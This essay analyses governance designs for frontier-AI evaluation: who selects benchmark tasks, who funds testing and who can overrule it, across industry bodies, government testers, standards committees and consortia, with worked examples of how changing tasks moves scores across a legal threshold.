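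ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the new body would write the testing protocols, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on security topics. A set of benchmarks would define which models count as frontier models, and start-ups and universities with weaker models wouldn't be expected to take part. Whoever picks those benchmarks therefore also decides which companies the body oversees, much as the choice of tasks determines who crosses a 60% threshold.

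Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry, because good testers and large-scale computing are expensive. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal for a body that would report to the SEC, and the White House was reviewing it in July.

Tech Policy Press objects that Google is also helping to define which harms deserve a special regulator. FARO would deal with national security and public safety, and existing law would cover most other harms. That boundary is set before anyone chooses tasks, so if the body's scope excludes discrimination, for example, nobody will propose a discrimination task, however fair the voting rules are.

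### A standards authority without a supervisor

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the federal version stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then reportedly decided to set up their own body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules on pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but how it would enforce them is unknown. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, though OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body.

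This plan copies FINRA's member funding but has no equivalent of the SEC, so no outside body could reverse a bad decision about a task. A member that disliked a decision could presumably leave.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has objected too. He accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, similarly called Amodei's latest proposals for mandatory audits and risk assessments "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If outside testing costs $10 million, for instance, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion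 a year and 10% for one that earns $100 million.

Both critics have interests at stake, since Cohere competes with the three companies and Sacks is a venture capitalist. The arithmetic still holds, and it applies to any duty with a fixed cost, whoever imposes it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI division, made promises to the White House by signing a voluntary accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

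Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. This is worse than FINRA's arrangement, in which firms pay into a common body. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic has suggested assigning assessors to companies at random. That would remove most of an assessor's reason to please a client and would stop a developer from trying five evaluators and submitting the lowest score.

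### Government testers

The main US testing body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and this year it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

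CAISSI's staff choose its tests, taxpayers fund it, and the administration can overrule it. Outsiders get some say in its methods. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people can do something with an AI system than without it. But commenting on guidance doesn't let outsiders challenge a particular task. CAISSI also has no power to make anyone act on a score.

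OpenAI wants to build this centre into the government's main testing body. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't address whether the centre should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found the same gap in a plan to make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release. Under that plan, the evaluator couldn't block a model, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

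A rule like that works only if the agency has enough staff. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied made 139 releases in 2025. If each evaluation took one team 30 days, evaluating every release would require 12 teams working every day of the year. Many releases wouldn't need a full evaluation, but an agency with three or four teams could still miss many deadlines.

Anthropic proposes a new agency that could test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In November Amodei also asked for evaluators inside the companies and for government authority to block training as well as releases. An agency with those powers would need a task list it could defend in court, because a developer would lose far more from a release blocked by a faulty test than from paying for extra testing.

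Meta takes nearly the opposite view. It rejects review before release and argues that delaying a model by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. It would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. That would help the government learn about new dangers early, but scores from a partly trained model wouldn't be final. Meta's policy statement doesn't mention an outside audit, though Meta has signed the accord that requires one.

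Independent critics disagree about how far to trust the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the government must have final authority over standards because developers have backslid on their own commitments. It also wants to protect penalties from "political whims". That is a real danger, since ARI (2026) reports that the administration regularly stops releases on unspecified criteria. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for a law that gives civil society a role, and reject both pure self-regulation and strict approval before release.

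Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office already has strong legal powers over developers. As part of the European Commission, it can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine the developer. The Commission picks its own tests, but it has few evaluators and hasn't published a task list for thresholds.

### Committees, consortia and the network

A formal standards committee gets its tasks from national delegations or from a balanced group of members. Members pay most of the costs, and a higher board can overrule the committee on appeal. The result is respected abroad, but a list of tasks could be useless by the time everyone agrees on it.

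An engineering consortium such as MLCommons can change its tests every six months. Its members, many of them companies that submit results, fund the work and choose the tests in working groups. They know how to make software run the same way on different machines, and failures to do this are a large part of what goes wrong in AI evaluations. But no outsider can overrule a working group, and MLCommons has little reason to employ virologists.

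The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes, and its guidance leaves the choice of tasks to each evaluator. Each government pays for its own institute and can ignore the others. The British member, the AI Security Institute, for example, offers to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute isn't trying to impose requirements.

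| Body | Who would choose the tasks | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies on security topics | Mostly AI companies | The federal government |
| FARO | Probably developers, within FARO's standards | AI companies | A federal agency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet known | Presumably its members | Nobody outside |
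| CAISSI | Its staff | US taxpayers | The administration |
| Anthropic's proposed agency | Presumably its staff | Not yet known | Presumably the courts and Congress |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Mostly EU taxpayers | The EU's courts, and its legislators for thresholds |
| Formal standards committee | National bodies or a balanced committee | Mostly members | A higher board |
| MLCommons | Working groups of members | Mostly member companies | Nobody outside |
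| International network | Each national institute | Governments | Each government, for its own institute |

### The 20 laboratory tasks under each design

Suppose each body has to decide whether to drop the 20 laboratory tasks that leading models have mastered. As before, dropping them would raise the score of a smaller developer's model from 58% to 62.5% and give that developer a legal duty.

If three leading developers controlled the industry body, they might well vote to drop the tasks. Their own models would score over 90% either way, so the change wouldn't affect their duties, but a smaller rival would have to pay for outside testing. Developers far above a threshold may therefore prefer a change that raises scores, because it puts everyone else above the threshold too. The three developers would also have a respectable technical reason for dropping the tasks, which makes Cohere's complaint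 hard to prove or dismiss in any single case. A board of independent experts, as Hassabis proposes, would be less tempted, provided the developers didn't choose the experts.

CAISI would have a practical reason to keep the tasks, because it also tests models from other countries, some of which may only just be reaching the dangerous level. It could decide within days, but the smaller developer would have no formal appeal, and under present US law the score wouldn't trigger a duty. The agency Anthropic proposes could attach a legal duty to the score, so it would have to give reasons for its decision and defend them in court.

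In the EU, a new task list wouldn't change any threshold until the Commission formally adopted it, which normally takes at least three months and gives the developer time to object. If the tasks were only part of the evidence on one model, the Commission could simply give them less weight.

An ISO committee that split 20 to 8 would keep the tasks, whether or not the eight opponents had a good argument.

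The dispute might never arise at MLCommons, because MLPerf reports each test separately. A working group could retire the old laboratory test, start a harder one and let readers compare models on each. That works well for readers, but a regulator with a single threshold would still have to combine the results.

Members of the international network could each decide which tasks to count. If Britain kept the tasks and Japan dropped them, the same model would score 58% in one country and 62.5% in the other. The network could discourage this by agreeing on a common list, but it couldn't stop a member from using a different one.

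### How the designs compare

| | Industry body | Government tester | Standards committee | Engineering consortium | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | High | Depends on hiring | Mixed | High in software, low in biology | High in a few countries |
| Independence from developers | Low without a supervisor | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Speed | High | High if it has enough staff | Low | High | Low for joint decisions |
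| Openness to challenge | Up to its founders | Fair in the EU, poor in the US | High | High for members | Low |
| Ability to keep secrets | Moderate | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Legal authority | None without a law | High in the EU, low in the US | High if a law adopts its work | None | None |
| Acceptance abroad | Low | Low | High | Moderate | High among members |

These are rough judgements, and several depend on details nobody has settled. An industry body with a strong supervisor would do much better on independence and legal authority. A government tester scores well on independence from developers but may be much less independent of politicians.

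Keeping held-out tasks secret is hard for an industry body because the people who know most about a task may work for a developer that wants to pass it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every company's models would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. An international network has the opposite problem to a closed national agency, since each additional government that sees a task is another possible source of leaks.

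American plans do poorly abroad partly because their backers want American control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. CAISSI's official duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Before adopting such a body's task list, a European regulator would almost certainly ask whose interests the list served. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, which suggests many governments want a say.

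### Splitting the work by function

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think that no single body should do everything. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, so two of the three have worked in the agencies that test models. They would separate three functions and pay for them differently:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
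- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for testing. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators are comparable.
- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do it, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights non-profit.

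They also want each company to commit money and model access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. This would address the concern that a maintainer has to please developers to get access to their new models. They suggest publishing ratings, giving detailed findings to the company in confidence, and classifying only the most sensitive details. A small group with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government wouldn't write the tests.

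This is the most carefully thought-out of the proposals. Paying for specifications and software separately is a good idea because a company can then pay for servers without having a say in what counts as dangerous. But the proposal leaves open who would own the task list, and each task falls into all three of its categories. The choice of skill belongs with the specifications, the environment and scoring program are infrastructure, and the evaluator decides which tasks to run. The faults in SWE-bench Verified were mostly in the tests that scored the answers. If industry-funded engineers wrote such tests, they could change scores without changing a specification, even by accident.

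The proposal's funding rule would allow "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards. Read literally, that excludes even a compulsory levy on developers that the government collects and gives to an independent board. Such a levy seems safe enough if companies can't reduce it or attach conditions, and it would probably last longer than donations.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue for certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one benchmark on one day, because models change quickly and the science of measurement is immature. This weakens the case for any fixed threshold, and it is a fair criticism of a law that treats a score of 59.9% differently from one of 60.1%. But a regulator that certifies processes still needs to test whether they work, and somebody has to choose the tasks for that test.

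### A divided design

A similar split could apply to the task list itself. A public authority would set the capabilities and the threshold, an independent panel would admit and retire tasks, and developers would propose and challenge tasks but not vote. It could work like this:

1. The authority consults the public, then publishes the capabilities, the weight of each category, the threshold and its reasons.
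2. Anyone can propose a task, but someone with no stake in the result writes the final version.
3. The panel tries out each task and decides whether to admit it. Its members serve fixed terms, and none does paid work for a developer.
4. Anyone can challenge a task. Specialists decide the technical question, and a separate group hears appeals about procedure.
5. Before a new list counts, the panel runs a fixed set of models on it and on the last list that the authority approved. If any score moves by more than two percentage points, the change goes to the authority.

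This seems to settle the laboratory dispute. If the authority has made coding and laboratory work each worth half of the score, the model in the running example scores 55% both before and after the panel drops 20 typical laboratory tasks.

But the tasks that leading models have mastered tend to be the easier ones, so a weaker model will probably have solved more of them than of the rest. Suppose the model solved 12 of those 20 tasks and 4 of the other 20. Dropping the easier tasks lowers its laboratory score from 40% to 20% and its overall score from 55% to 45%.

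A stronger model could escape its duty this way. Suppose it solves 80% of the coding tasks, 18 of the 20 easier laboratory tasks and four of the harder ones:

| | Coding | Laboratory work | Overall score | Duty at 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 laboratory tasks | 80% | 55% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the 20 harder ones | 80% | 20% | 50% | No |

The model can still do everything it could before, including 18 tasks at a level that may already be dangerous. Fixed category weights can't prevent the score from falling, and here they make it fall further. If every task counted equally, the score would fall only from 70% to 65%, and the duty would remain.

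Step 5 catches the problem, since 17.5 points is far more than two. The authority could then keep the easier tasks in a separate set for the threshold while the panel removed them from the public ranking. Or it could use anchor tasks to work out an equivalent, lower threshold. Either way, the authority, which answers to the public, would decide who has the duty, and the panel would supply the evidence.

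### What it would cost

The panel's staff would be fairly cheap. Suppose the panel replaces 40 of the suite's 100 tasks each year and rejects half the proposals it receives, so it needs 80. If each proposal takes ten working days to write, six for specialists to check, and five for an engineer to build and attack, all 80 would take 1,680 days. Checking all 100 current tasks once a year, at six days each, would add 600. At 220 working days per person, the work would take just over ten full-time people.

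Computing, secure rooms and lawyers would add to this cost, and some tasks would take much longer than 21 days, but the total is still small beside what AI companies spend on a single large model. Finding the people is harder than paying for the work. Nguyen and colleagues observe that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. They recommend scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to bring some of it back, though scholarships would take years to produce experienced specialists such as virologists.

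The divided design is also slower than a single agency. A panel could remove a broken task within days, but a change that went back to the authority might take two or three months if the public could comment. During that time the old tasks would keep counting, with their known faults published beside the scores.

### The strongest objections

The most serious practical objection to a panel without developers is that its members, meeting only now and then, won't know how the newest models behave. Developers can test the proposed tasks and object in writing, but the panel still has to understand the objection. If it doesn't, it will either defer to the developer's engineers, who then decide in practice which tasks count, or ignore them and keep bad tasks. The panel therefore needs strong full-time staff as well as distinguished members.

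A second worry is that the public authority may misuse its power. An administration that stops releases on unspecified criteria could set a threshold just below the score of a company it dislikes, or raise one to spare a company it favours. Having a separate panel choose the tasks makes this harder to hide, because the authority would have to act through a published threshold. The rules could also require the authority to fix the threshold before the panel shows it any model's score. But if the same president can replace the head of the authority and all the panel's members, separating the two bodies does little to prevent abuse. Staggered terms, several appointing bodies and a right to go to court would help.

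Dividing responsibility between the two bodies will also cause trouble. A task about designing a protein could be classed as biology, chemistry or coding, and its weight depends on which is chosen. When a dangerous model passes the evaluation, the authority can blame the tasks and the panel can blame the threshold, whereas a single agency would be easier to hold responsible.

Some developers will say it's unfair to bind them by tests they can't vote on. This isn't a strong objection by itself, because car makers and drug companies also must follow rules they don't vote on. It becomes stronger if the panel leaves developers' challenges unanswered for months, so the panel needs a legal deadline for replies.

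Foreign governments might not accept the panel either. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. As an easier first step, members of the international network could rerun a sample of each other's tests, as chemical laboratories do with a new method. Countries could then share tasks and results but set their own thresholds. A government that worries more about biological weapons could choose a lower threshold for laboratory work without writing 100 new tasks.

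The design would need some adjustment in the EU, where the law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an outside body. The panel might only be able to recommend lists for the Commission to adopt. The Commission could still commit to publishing its reasons whenever it departed from a recommendation.

### Which design suits which use

An engineering consortium is probably best for comparing models in research, because mistakes do little harm, speed matters, and rivals have good reasons to report each other's attempts to game the evaluation. Developers can vote, as long as the results show who wrote each task. Ranking models on a leaderboard doesn't justify setting up a public authority.

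Tests used for voluntary commitments need more independence, because a company shouldn't be able to change a test it has promised to abide by. The planned Standards Authority could maintain a suite of these tests if people without ties to its founders chose the tasks and held a clear majority on its board. CAISSI or another government institute could check a sample of the results by rerunning the tests. A company's promise should name the version of the suite, so that the auditors hired under the White House accord could check whether the company kept it. An audit that checks only whether the company followed its own process won't show whether the tasks were sound.

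A voluntary body can also become compulsory later, as Hassabis intends. The people who chose the tasks when little depended on them would then decide which models could be sold, under rules they had written for an easier job. Any law that makes this change should require the public authority to approve the selection rules again and to remove voting members with ties to developers.

A divided design is worth the trouble when legal thresholds depend on the scores. Experts would answer the questions that have right answers, and the body that sets the threshold would have to defend it in public. Before there is a law, the panel could run its suite for a year with no duties attached, publish how much the scores move each time the tasks change, and let developers and outsiders challenge the tasks. If the scores of unchanged models still moved by five or ten points between versions of the suite,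 legislators would know not to attach a duty to those scores yet.
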